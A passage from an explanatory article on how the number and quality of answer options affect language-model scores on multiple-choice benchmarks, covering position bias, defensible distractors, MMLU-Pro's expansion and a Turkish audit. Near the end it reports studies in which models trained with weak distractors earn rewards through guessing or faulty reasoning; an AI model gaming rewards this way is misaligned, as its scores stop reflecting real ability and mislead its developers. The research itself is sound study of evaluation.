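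Choosing the nearest option can also raise a model's score. If a model calculates 22.8 when the answer is 23, it may still choose 23. Song and colleagues found this in only about 1% of Gemma's faulty multiple-choice replies, but it probably matters more on harder calculations, where models make more numerical mistakes.

### Compared with short answers

If a model solved each problem before looking at the options, it should do at least as well with eleven options as with none. Compared with their short-answer scores, GPT-3.5 and Gemma did better with five options and worse with eleven. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 83.7% with five options, 79.6% with none and 71.7% with eleven. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to solve the problems, depending on the number of options.

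On bAbI, the effect of listing options varied more between models. Llama 8B scored 53.7% without options and 69.7% with five, possibly because a list of rooms shows what kind of answer is expected. GPT-3.5's score fell from 52.7% to 38.3%, although its written reasoning was better with the list.

Across all three versions of the GSM8K lists, short answers were significantly better than five-option questions in 8 of 15 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Four of the 8 come from the version in which "something else" was always correct, so they are evidence about that option more than about multiple choice in general.

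The researchers also tried true-or-false questions, asking whether a proposed answer to a GSM8K problem was right. Gemma scored 98.3% when the answer was right and 10.0% when it was wrong, so it was evidently replying "true" to nearly everything. GPT-3.5 leaned towards "false", scoring 75.7% when the answer was right and 96.7% when it was wrong.

Newer models can gain far more from a list of options. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on 670 problems in atmospheric science, first with four options and then by having them write a program to calculate the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with options, after correction for chance, and 61.9% without them, even though any answer within 20% of the official one was accepted. Across six models the gap was 20 to 39 points,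 and it was still 12 to 27 points when problems with faulty official answers were removed. In many of the replies, the model reached the same wrong value in both versions but got the multiple-choice version right by choosing the nearest option. GPT-4o had little to gain from options on GSM8K, since it solved 92% of the problems without them.

Multiple-choice and short-answer scores do rise together across a wide range of models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, turned GSM8K into multiple-choice questions with two to eight options and tested 60 open models. The correlation with short-answer scores was between 0.80 and 0.88 for every number of options. Even with that correlation across models from 60 million to more than 70 billion parameters, one model could still easily lose 20 points. The models did not write out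 any working on the multiple-choice questions, because the testers read the answers from token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues took their distractors from wrong answers that language models had given. When they used random numbers near the right answer instead, the average correlation between multiple-choice and short-answer scores fell from 0.86 to 0.71. The distractors in the five-versus-eleven experiment are more like the random numbers than the real mistakes, so its scores may be a poorer guide to problem-solving ability than scores from tests with better-written distractors.

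### Weaknesses of the experiment

Llama 1B's scores probably reflect the format of its answers more than its arithmetic. It scored 10.7% on GSM8K with five options, well below the chance level of 20%, although its working was correct on 46.3% of the problems. According to NVIDIA, the same model scores 49.3% on MMLU's four-option questions when the prompt contains five worked examples, so it can choose from a list after seeing examples. Song and colleagues' scoring program required the letter of the correct option unless the answer was "something else", so a reply that gave the right number without its letter would have been marked wrong.

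Such strictness can lower the scores of even more recent models. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, Kim and Jung scored GPT-4.1-nano at 78.1% with a program that allowed small variations in format and at 47.0% with one that didn't. GPT-5-mini's score was the same either way. Missing letters may therefore explain some of the losses of GPT-3.5 and Gemma too. The published breakdown of errors covers only five-option lists, so it doesn't show whether the problem became worse with eleven.

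Grading the working involves some judgement. Each student graded different models, so a difference in reasoning accuracy between two models could partly reflect who graded them. Comparisons between five and eleven options are more reliable, because the same student graded both for a given model. Some of the published percentages are impossible with 300 questions (89.45% would be 268.35 correct answers), so the totals presumably leave out a few replies.

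Each model also answered each version only once, with one set of distractors. Part of any difference could come from the particular numbers or their positions, and repeating the test with newly drawn options would show how much.

All five models are now old, but a stronger model can still lose accuracy when options are added. GPT-4o's scores on GSM8K stayed steady, whereas GPT-6 Astra lost 10.6 points in Bayram's Turkish test when the options went from five to ten. One difference is that GPT-6 Astra often answered without reasoning, which it used on only 29.9% of the questions with five options and 48.2% with ten. The Turkish questions also covered many school and professional subjects, in which a borrowed option may be much harder to rule out than an impossible count such as 24.15 yellow cars.

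## Why models choose worse from longer lists

GPT-3.5 lost 12 points on GSM8K mostly because it chose worse among the options, not because it reasoned worse. The longer prompt may have been harder to handle, or the model may have favoured certain positions in the list. It may also be harder to tell the right answer from ten wrong ones than from four. These explanations are hard to separate with only six extra options, so researchers have tested them on much longer lists.

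In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same questions with 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 options. In one task, built from the question set HotpotQA, the model had to pick the passage relevant to a question. In another, built from the hospital records in MIMIC, it had to pick a patient's diagnosis.

Accuracy fell on every task as the list grew. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, increasing the number of options from 5 to 160 lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini. The lower odds of guessing correctly would explain only about 1 point of Llama's drop and 3 points of Phi's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined less, but its accuracy on the diagnosis task still fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Some of the added diagnoses may also have fitted the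 patient, so part of that drop may be due to errors in the test. Asking Llama to reason in writing, criticise its own answer or compare options in pairs sometimes raised its accuracy, but accuracy still fell as options were added.

### The shrinking lead of the right answer

Lin and colleagues also measured how close each choice was. The options were numbered, and an option's score was the logarithm of the probability that the model would answer with its number. The gold margin is the key's score minus the strongest distractor's score. If the key has a probability of 60% and the strongest distractor 20%, the margin is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A negative margin means that a distractor scored higher than the key.

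When the number of options on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the key's average length-adjusted margin over the strongest distractor fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi. For Llama, the key's score fell steeply while the strongest distractor's stayed fairly level. Lin and colleagues conclude that the margin shrinks mainly because the model loses confidence in the right answer, rather than because the distractors become more competitive.

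However, the same pattern could appear without any change in how the model judges the key. Suppose that each option has a fixed strength and that its probability is its share of the total strength. In a five-option list, the key has a strength of 8, the strongest distractor has 1 and the other three distractors have 1 between them, so the key gets 80% and the strongest distractor 10%. A longer list adds a distractor of strength 2, and the other distractors now total 10. The key drops to 40%, while the strongest distractor, which is now the new one, still gets 10%. The key is still eight times as likely as the original strongest distractor, but only four times as likely as the new one. A falling score for the key is therefore compatible with more competitive distractors. When Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities, the strongest distractor's probability did rise.

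A better test follows the same two options as the list grows. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, ran this test on Laya, a small model that returns a probability for every option instead of writing text. As they added options, the key's lead over a given distractor grew by between 0.24 and 2.07 on the logarithmic scale for each doubling of the list. Accuracy still fell, and they could predict it to within 4.7 points from separate comparisons of the key with each distractor. For Laya, then, a longer list mostly meant more chances that some distractor would get a higher probability than the key.

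Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found that adding options did little harm once the key's strongest rival was on the list. They started with the key and that rival, then added up to 253 other options. Jev, a commercial model of the same type as Laya, lost 3.9 points when all the additions came from unrelated subjects, and 1.5 points when the researchers used up the other options from the same subject before adding unrelated ones.

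Ordinary language models may be less steady. In the same study, adding one option typically shifted Qwen3.5-4B's odds between the key and its rival by a factor of two to three, on questions where Jev had found the choice close. The model's comparison of two options therefore depends on what else is listed, but the shifts went in both directions, so they don't by themselves explain a fall in accuracy.

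### Displacing an early favourite

The key's position also mattered in Lin and colleagues' experiments. They first gave the model a list without the key and noted which distractor the model scored highest. Then they inserted the key at different places and checked whether the model changed its answer. With 80 options, Llama gave the key a lower probability the later it appeared, and more often stayed with the distractor it had first scored highest. Stronger models sometimes recovered slightly when the key was near the very end.

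The models' ordinary answers were also concentrated near the top of the list. On the diagnosis task with 160 options, the first fifth of the list held about a fifth of the correct answers but received 81% of Llama's answers, 69% of Phi's and 46% of Qwen3-30B's. Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that the first option had the highest number. The models' answers were still concentrated among the early options, which rules out a simple bias toward low numbers.

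The study also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes to the model's next token. Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi gave more to the later options, yet both mostly chose early ones, so uneven attention does not adequately explain their choices.

The position shares limit how much of the loss this preference can explain. A model's correct answers in any part of the list can't exceed the share of its answers that fall there, or the share of keys that do. Llama could therefore get at most 20% from the first fifth of the list, plus the 19% of its answers that fell elsewhere. That caps its accuracy at about 39%, so its preference for early options is enough to keep its score low. Phi's cap is 49%, but its accuracy was 9%, so most of its errors had some other cause.

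### One faulty sentence among a hundred

Lee and Son had models look for the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake. Their experiment helps to show whether position bias causes failure or results from it. Each distractor had to pass three spelling checkers, and each faulty sentence had to fail all three.

The distractors came from one of two pools. The easy pool contained shorter, grammatically simpler sentences, and the full pool added longer, more complex ones. The table gives chance-corrected accuracy in percent.

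| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 | Full pool, 4 | Full pool, 10 | Full pool, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 71.4 |
| A.X-4.0 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 56.2 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.5 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 20.4 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 13.1 |

A.X-4.0 lost less than 2 points on the easy pool and 29 on the full one, although both tests had the same number of options and the same faulty sentences. This model can evidently handle a hundred options if each distractor is easy to rule out.

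With 100 options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the key was there. For EXAONE the excess was 31 points. On the easy pool the excess was only 9 points for HyperCLOVAX-Think and 2 for EXAONE, so these models seem to choose early options when they can't find the mistake. The other three models had an excess of less than 3 points in either pool, and A.X-4.0 slightly favoured the end of the list. A.X-4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost 25 points or more on the full pool, so a longer list can greatly reduce performance even without a preference for early options.

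### Prompt length

More options also make the prompt longer, and language models often do worse with long inputs. Lin and colleagues tested this by keeping the options fixed and adding between 235 and 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, made by repeating a neutral 47-token passage.

On HotpotQA, the extra text raised Phi's accuracy by 2.5 to 7 points and Llama's by 0.5 to 2, and lowered Qwen3-30B's by half a point at most. On the diagnosis task, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points for Phi, 3.5 to 8.5 for Llama and 1 to 4.5 for Qwen3-30B. The losses hardly grew with the amount of text. Phi lost 5.5 points with the shortest addition and 5 with the longest. Going from 5 options to 160 on the same task lowered its accuracy by 76 points.

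The control doesn't rule out prompt length as a cause for the longest lists. Prompts with 160 options averaged about 14,400 tokens on HotpotQA and 18,600 on the diagnosis task, well beyond the control's longest addition. A model can also ignore a repeated passage, but it has to read the options. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

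Lists of short options give stronger evidence that the length of the text is not the main cause. In a task built from arXiv papers, accuracy declined as the list grew, even though 160 options took up only about 1,400 tokens in total.

Lee and Son ran a similar control with four kinds of padding: Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols, and a list of meaningless Korean entries. Each added roughly 1,700 to 2,600 tokens, nearly as many as going from 4 sentences to 100 adds. With 100 options, no kind of padding lowered either Gemini model's score by more than about 1 point, or A.X-4.0's by more than 5. But English prose lowered HyperCLOVAX-Think's score by up to 48 points on the easy pool, while the other kinds lowered it by between 2 and 16. For that model, the content of the irrelevant text evidently mattered more than its length.

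Some apparent failures on long lists come from the software around the model. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) asked models to match requests to a virtual assistant with the user's intention. The English version of Laya fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50 because its software cut off the description of every option to fit a length limit. With 50 options, Qwen3.6-27B scored 41.5% when it had to write out a probability for each one but 95.2% when the researchers read the probabilities directly, which shows that it could still tell the options apart.

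In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) extended MMLU-Pro questions from 10 options to 15 and 20 and examined the final set of internal values that Qwen2.5-3B uses to predict its next token. With more options, a smaller share of those values carried most of the activity. The same happened with longer texts and harder mathematics, so it appears to be a general sign of difficulty and can't show which explanation is right.

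### Position bias in ordinary tests

Position bias appears in lists of ten options as well as in lists of 80 or more. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, in the original order and with the correct answer moved to each of the ten positions in turn. The gap between a model's best and worst score ranged from 2.9 points for Qwen3-30B to 23.8 for Ministral-3-8B. Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order and 35.8% with the correct answer in the worst position.

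Several effects contribute to these gaps. Nowak and colleagues also moved the correct answers in the worked examples at the start of the prompt, and some models copy patterns from those examples. Several models scored above 90% this way on questions made of random words, which no knowledge could help them answer. Many models also did best on MMLU-Pro in its original order, possibly in part because they had seen the questions in training.

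Larger models and written reasoning reduce the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every four-option MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. When the models answered immediately, without worked examples, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. The improvement didn't always carry over to other languages. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese.

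*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that answers depend more on the order of the options as the list grows, because the models are more often uncertain. Across five datasets with 3 to 20 options, shuffling the list changed 18.6% of the answers given by Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Some of these changes were from one wrong answer to another, or from wrong to right, so they don't amount to an 18.6-point loss of accuracy.

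### Smaller groups and shuffled orders

If models struggle to compare many options at once, dividing the list should help. Lin and colleagues split the list into small groups, had the model choose one option from each, and repeated the process with the winners until one was left. With 160 options on HotpotQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 57.5% to 71.0%. The method took 42 calls to the model per question, the number that groups of five would need (32 in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1).

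Llama chose the correct answer from five options about 95% of the time. An answer eliminated in one round can't return, so four rounds at that rate would give about 82% accuracy. The actual result was lower, presumably because the correct answer competes in later rounds with distractors that have already won a group. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than very small ones.

Lin and colleagues' other remedy was to show the model the whole list in several random orders and, if its picks differed, have it choose among them. They report 76.5% for Llama with this method, using an average of 5.8 calls. With 160 options, they report a gain of roughly 20 points from the two remedies on both HotpotQA and the diagnosis task.

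The gain from shuffling is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different sets of random orders, with Llama on HotpotQA and 160 options, the average was 54.4%, slightly worse than asking once. The five results differed by about one percentage point, so the choice of random orders can't explain the gap between this average and the 76.5% in the other test. The two tests must have differed in some other way.

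Dividing the list shortens the prompt, reduces the number of rival options and limits the effect of position all at once, so its success doesn't show which change helped. Shuffling leaves the length and the number of rivals unchanged in the first stage, so a reliable gain from it would be good evidence that position was lowering the model's accuracy.

Elsewhere, the remedies have had mixed results. The method in *Consider, Then Choose*, which narrows the list to a few leading options before comparing them, made the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B completely independent of the original order. It was about as accurate as averaging over rotated lists, except on reasoning questions, where it did worse. Averaging over ten orders gained Laya at most 2.2 points, which Khan and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. When Rafe and Das had models choose a broad category first and then an option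 within it, Jev's accuracy with 150 options fell from 91.3% to 67.3%. Choosing in stages helps only if the first stage is easier than the original question, and Jev picked the right category only 70.3% of the time.

### Between five options and eleven

Prompt length is very unlikely to matter at this scale. In the Korean experiment, going from 4 sentences to 10 added only about 175 tokens, and the six extra numbers in a GSM8K list add even fewer.

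The Korean results suggest that extra distractors can hurt on short lists. When the number of options from the full pool rose from 4 to 10, the chance-corrected scores of the two Gemini models fell by about 2 points, A.X-4.0's by 8, HyperCLOVAX-Think's by 11 and EXAONE's by 15. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 30 faulty sentences. The task is also an unusually severe test, because the model has to check every sentence for mistakes, whereas someone who has calculated that there are 23 yellow cars only needs to find 23 on the list.

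Strong models lose little accuracy on longer lists when the distractors are easier to dismiss. In Rafe and Das's test, Gemma-4-31B scored 99.5% with 5 options and 98.0% with 20. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, found that the know-or-guess model described the scores of four language models well for lists of 2 to 10 options. The fit looks better than it should because it also includes lists with a single option, where every language model scores 100%.

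Khan and colleagues offer a formula that allows for larger losses. For Laya, the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were inversely proportional to the number of distractors raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. Going from five options to eleven raises the number of distractors from four to ten. Under the formula, a model with 90% accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, would fall to between 80% and 83%. If the model lost only lucky guesses, it would fall to 88.6%. The formula predicted Laya's accuracy to within about a point on lists of up to 24 options from similar subjects, but it was wrong by 5 to 11 points on longer lists that mixed five sets of labels. The same powers may not hold for other models.

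Position bias probably contributes to the losses of small models that answer without reasoning, such as some of those in Nowak and colleagues' test. It's a less convincing explanation for a stronger model like GPT-6 Astra, which chose a borrowed option in 89% of its new errors in Bayram's Turkish test. Five of the nine distractors were borrowed, so if the model had chosen wrong answers by position alone, the share would have been about 56%. Something about the borrowed options themselves led the model to choose them more often, and in some cases it may have chosen them because they were correct.

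## Whether the added options are wrong, and how tempting they are

An added option can be implausible, tempting but wrong, or correct. The difference matters in the genetics problem, where the correct answer is that 38/400 of the population carries the harmful allele but should not develop the cancer.

Adding 500/400 would change little, because a share of the population can't exceed 1. Adding 39/400 would make the question harder for a good reason. It is the share of people with at least one copy of the allele, so it would tempt anyone who forgot to exclude those who are ill. Adding 19/200 would give the question two correct answers, because 19/200 equals 38/400. A model that chose it would be right but get no credit. Such an option is defensible, meaning that a well-informed person could reasonably choose it.

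Test-writers can easily add defensible options by accident when a stem contains "not" or "except". For example, if a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the key is "shark", adding "penguin" from another zoology question creates a second correct answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes the same problem with city names added to existing questions. City names are irrelevant to most questions, but they satisfied some negative stems and were plausible answers to questions about places.

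### Options that give the answer away

When wrong options are borrowed at random from other questions, a model can often dismiss them without knowing the answer. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) raises this possibility for the multiple-choice questions it made from open ones. It therefore includes a second version of some questions, for which Llama-3.1-70B wrote more plausible wrong answers.

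Even options from the right subject can contain clues to the correct answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested a method that doesn't use the question. For each set of options, they found the five Wikipedia passages that best matched all the options together, assigned each passage to the option it most resembled, and picked the option with the most passages. On four-option school science questions, this method picked the correct option 34.0% of the time, 9 percentage points above chance. On three sets of university exam questions, it beat chance by 0.9 to 5.9 points.

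The size of the clue depended on the source of the distractors. When Qwen3-80B wrote new distractors to replace the originals in the science questions, the method's advantage over chance rose to 14 points. With distractors from Gemma 4 31B, the method did worse than chance. So although a longer list of options lowers the score expected from blind guessing, a model may still have other ways to find the correct answer.

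### Options that are also correct

The number of models that choose a distractor doesn't show whether it is tempting but wrong or could be defended as correct. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning, some questions had one distractor written by an expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. When the 17 models tested answered these questions wrongly, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time and each generated one about 39.0% of the time on average. The generated distractors may have been more tempting, or more of them may have been correct. Models from the Qwen family were no better than others at avoiding them.

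Generated distractors can themselves be correct. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, a study of how to train models on exam questions, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) repeatedly generated new distractors for 5,000 medical questions. For 222 of the questions (4.4%), at least one proposed distractor meant the same as the key, such as "thiamine" when the key was "vitamin B1". The check looked only for identical meanings, so it would miss a different answer that was also correct.

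People also find these cases hard to judge. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts reviewed 150 generated questions about public health and agreed on 81% of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.39, which implies that they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. Their disagreements were often about how much ambiguity a valid question could contain and how different its options had to be.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an automated audit of 1,682 multiple-choice coding questions, which included running some of the code. The audit classified 43.2% of the questions as invalid because the answer key was wrong or another option was also correct.

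### How MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten

Wang and colleagues tried harder than most to remove defensible options from MMLU-Pro. They gave 13,937 MMLU questions to eight small open models and dropped the 5,886 that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. In the finished exam, 57% of the questions come from MMLU and 34% from the website.

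The problems from the website and TheoremQA had no answer options, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote three distractors for each. It then wrote six more for every question in the exam. Its instructions included an example about the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members and ten rotating members. One new distractor described a council with seven permanent members, and another a council with 20 members.

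That example shows that extra options can add little. Someone who knows only that the council has 15 members, five of them permanent, can rule out two of the original four options and seven of the final ten, which leaves three candidates instead of two. This person's chance of guessing correctly falls from 50% to 33%, while a blind guesser's falls from 25% to 10%.

Experts reviewed the questions in two stages. They first checked the answers and removed unsuitable questions, such as those that needed a missing picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro then answered the questions again to flag distractors that might be correct, and the experts examined them. In all, the experts recorded 2,266 cases of correct options marked as wrong, 844 wrong answer keys and 1,263 bad questions. They deleted the distractors that could be defended as correct, which is why 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options.

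The experts relied on Gemini to find suspicious distractors, so they could have missed some. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives examples of the remaining errors and traces most of them to the expansion from four options to ten. In one problem, the correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 metres even though 209.1 is one of the options. In a virology question, the original answer was that the virus "induces apoptosis via caspases". GPT-4-Turbo added the option that it "causes the cell to explode through rapid replication", which the audit treats as a possible second correct answer.

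### Why MMLU-Pro's lower scores aren't all due to its options

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has more options but also harder questions, because it drops 5,886 easy MMLU questions and adds new problems. If GPT-4o had answered all the dropped questions correctly, it would have scored about 80% on the remaining MMLU questions with no added options. Removing easy questions could therefore explain about half of the 16-point fall, and the new problems could explain some of the rest.

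The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo also grew, from 2.2 points on MMLU to 8.9 on MMLU-Pro. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, going from four options to ten would widen the gap by only a fifth, to about 2.6 points. The rest of the increase must come from harder questions, more tempting distractors or both.

Guo and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of the options alone. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made shorter versions by dropping distractors at random. They trained copies of two small models on each version and tested them on 1,413 questions kept out of training. The table compares the copy trained and tested with four options to the copy trained and tested with ten.

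| Model | 4 options | 10 options | Predicted for 10 from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 58.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 65.2% | 50.1% | 58.2% |

Both models lost about twice as much accuracy as guessing alone would explain, so the number of options does seem to matter on these questions, at least for small models. Some of the extra loss may come from distractors that are defensible answers, because dropping distractors at random removes many of those too.

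### A study that found no clear effect

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, gave GPT-3.5 questions with two, three and four options and concluded that the number of options did not seem to influence performance. However, they compared calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, not accuracy. A model could get many more questions right without this gap changing, as long as its confidence rose too.

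The results also varied widely across the four sets of about 300 questions each. Going from four options to two reduced the calibration error from 0.492 to 0.280 on school science questions but increased it from 0.317 to 0.427 on Chinese exam questions. The study always put the correct answer last, which is a poor way to test a model with position bias. In a separate test that also put the correct answer last, GPT-3.5 scored only 20.3% on four-option questions about maternity and infant care. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that adding options lowers accuracy.

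### The Turkish experiment

Bayram's Turkish MMLU Pro is the clearest case of added options breaking questions. To lengthen each list from five options to ten, Bayram collected up to 100 options from similar questions in the same subject. Gemma 4 26B then chose five of them. It was instructed to avoid other correct answers, but it had to choose five even if none was suitable. No person reviewed its choices before the test.

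GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions in both forms, and its accuracy was 10.6 points lower with the longer lists. In its 115 new errors, it chose a borrowed option 102 times and an original distractor 11 times, and it gave no valid answer twice.

Bayram used a list of Turkish words and verb endings to identify negative stems, such as those asking which statement is wrong. The losses were much larger on these questions.

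| Stems | Questions | Five options | Ten options | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | 66 | 5 |
| Other | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 49 | 6 |

GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 24.4 points on questions with negative stems and by 5.9 points on the others. Negative stems made up a quarter of the questions but accounted for 61 of the 104 net losses, and the model chose a borrowed option on 64 of the 66 negative-stem questions that it newly got wrong. This pattern would be expected if many borrowed options were also correct. Negative wording itself doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, because the model scored only 1.2 points lower on negative stems than on the rest across all 6,200 questions in the original five-option exam.

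Guessing alone would account for only about 0.6 points of the 5.9-point fall on the other questions. Some of these questions may also have had second correct answers, but tempting distractors could have contributed to the fall. Position may have contributed too, since the order of the original options changed on 973 of the 981 questions. Differences in length probably weren't the main cause. Borrowed options tended to be shorter, but accuracy still fell by 9.3 points on 151 questions where the two groups of options had similar average lengths.

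### What the audit can and can't settle

Bayram also had two people review a sample of 200 of the 12,000 questions. The first reviewer recorded more than one defensible answer for 47 questions, and the second did so for 31, with another 25 unresolved. The first reviewer judged both the key and a borrowed option defensible on 43 questions, and the second on 15.

The sample included many negative stems by design. Adjusted for this, the share of questions with a defensible borrowed option was 15.6% in the first reviewer's records and 6.3% in the second's. A model that chose evenly among the correct answers would lose roughly 7 to 12 points at the first rate and about 3 to 5 at the second, depending on how many borrowed options were correct on each question. Defensible options could therefore account for nearly all of the 10.6-point fall or for less than half of it.

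The audit has serious weaknesses. The reviewers were native Turkish speakers with university degrees, but they weren't experts in each subject. Bayram couldn't establish whether the reviewers had used AI. Corrections to the second reviewer's records drew on the first reviewer's answers, so the two sets aren't independent. A script produced the second reviewer's ratings of the borrowed options, and it marked all 1,000 as valid distractors.

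Bayram doesn't recommend using the ten-option scores to rank models, and suggests allowing fewer than five added options when there aren't enough clearly wrong ones.

### What a wrong answer reveals

When distractors really are wrong, a model's choice among them says something about its ability. The nominal response model, which Bock published in 1972 for human tests, describes how this works. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, where zero is average. Each option i has a number cᵢ for its general appeal and a number aᵢ for how its appeal changes with ability. The probability of choosing option i is

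P(i) = e^(aᵢθ + cᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

where the sum covers all the options. Suppose a question has a key with a = 1 and c = 0, a tempting distractor with a = 0 and c = 0.5, and an implausible one with a = −1 and c = −0.5. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Ability θ | Key | Tempting distractor | Implausible distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 0 | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% |
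| 1 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% |

When they get a question wrong, weak test-takers choose each distractor equally often, whereas strong ones mostly choose the tempting one. A test-taker who picks the implausible distractor is therefore probably weaker than one who picks the tempting one, although both score zero. Fei and colleagues found that models with partial knowledge tended to choose Saturn in a science question whose answer is the Sun.

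Fei and colleagues adapted this model to language models by adding terms for position bias, overall confidence, and what a language model does when a question is too hard for it. They ranked 189 language models using only their wrong answers, and the result nearly matched the ranking based on all the information, with a correlation of 0.943 (1 means identical rankings). When they used only whether each answer was right or wrong, the correlation was 0.979.

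Their ability estimates also agreed better than raw accuracy did with rankings based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. Across 48 models, the correlation with those rankings was 0.920 for the estimates, 0.866 for accuracy and 0.831 for Bock's original model. Recording which distractor a model chose was therefore not enough to improve on accuracy without the extra terms.

More options don't necessarily provide more of this information. Fei and colleagues counted a distractor as informative if it was the most likely answer at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tended to have more informative distractors, and many averaged more than one per question, but a ten-option question has nine distractors. The model can also help find defensible distractors, because an option that strong models choose more often than weak ones do may be correct.

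### Training with different distractors

Distractors also affect what a model learns when developers train it on multiple-choice questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each question several times and is rewarded for each correct final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues studied how this problem changes with the number and quality of the distractors.

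In the experiment with shortened MMLU-Pro questions, models generally did best when the test questions had about as many options as the training questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Options in training | Tested with 2 | Tested with 4 | Tested with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 67.8% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 69.8% | 58.6% |

The copy trained with two options beat the one trained with ten by 3.3 points on the two-option test but trailed it by 6.2 points on the ten-option test. How far a model's score drops on longer lists therefore depends partly on how many options it was trained with. Qwen2-7B showed a similar but less regular pattern.

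The strength of the distractors used in training also mattered. Guo and colleagues reduced questions to the key and one distractor, measuring a distractor's strength by how often the model had picked it when it answered wrongly. They then tested the trained models on questions with ten options. Llama scored 49.4% after training with the weakest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the strongest. Qwen2 scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%. Training with the weakest distractors clearly produced lower scores than training with random ones, but the advantage of the strongest over random ones was too small to distinguish from chance on 1,413 questions.

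With the weakest distractors, the models quickly learned to get many training questions right on every attempt and wrote shorter answers, so they could evidently earn rewards without much reasoning. In a separate check, DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged replies that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and people verified its judgements. Going from two options to ten reduced the share of these replies from 24.1% to 9.5%, and replacing weak distractors with stronger ones reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0%.

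Guo and colleagues built a training method around this result. A language model generates new distractors for a question, and each one replaces the weakest existing distractor only if it misleads the model being trained more often. The method also removes new distractors that mean the same as the key, since it would otherwise tend to select them. Compared with training on the original four-option medical questions, the method raised the average score on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2 and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama.

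## How "none of the above" changes scores

Good distractors are hard to write, and those written by language models are sometimes correct answers. "None of the above" (NOTA) needs no writing, so a program can add it to thousands of questions. Its effect on scores depends mostly on whether the right answer is still among the options.

### Three ways to add it

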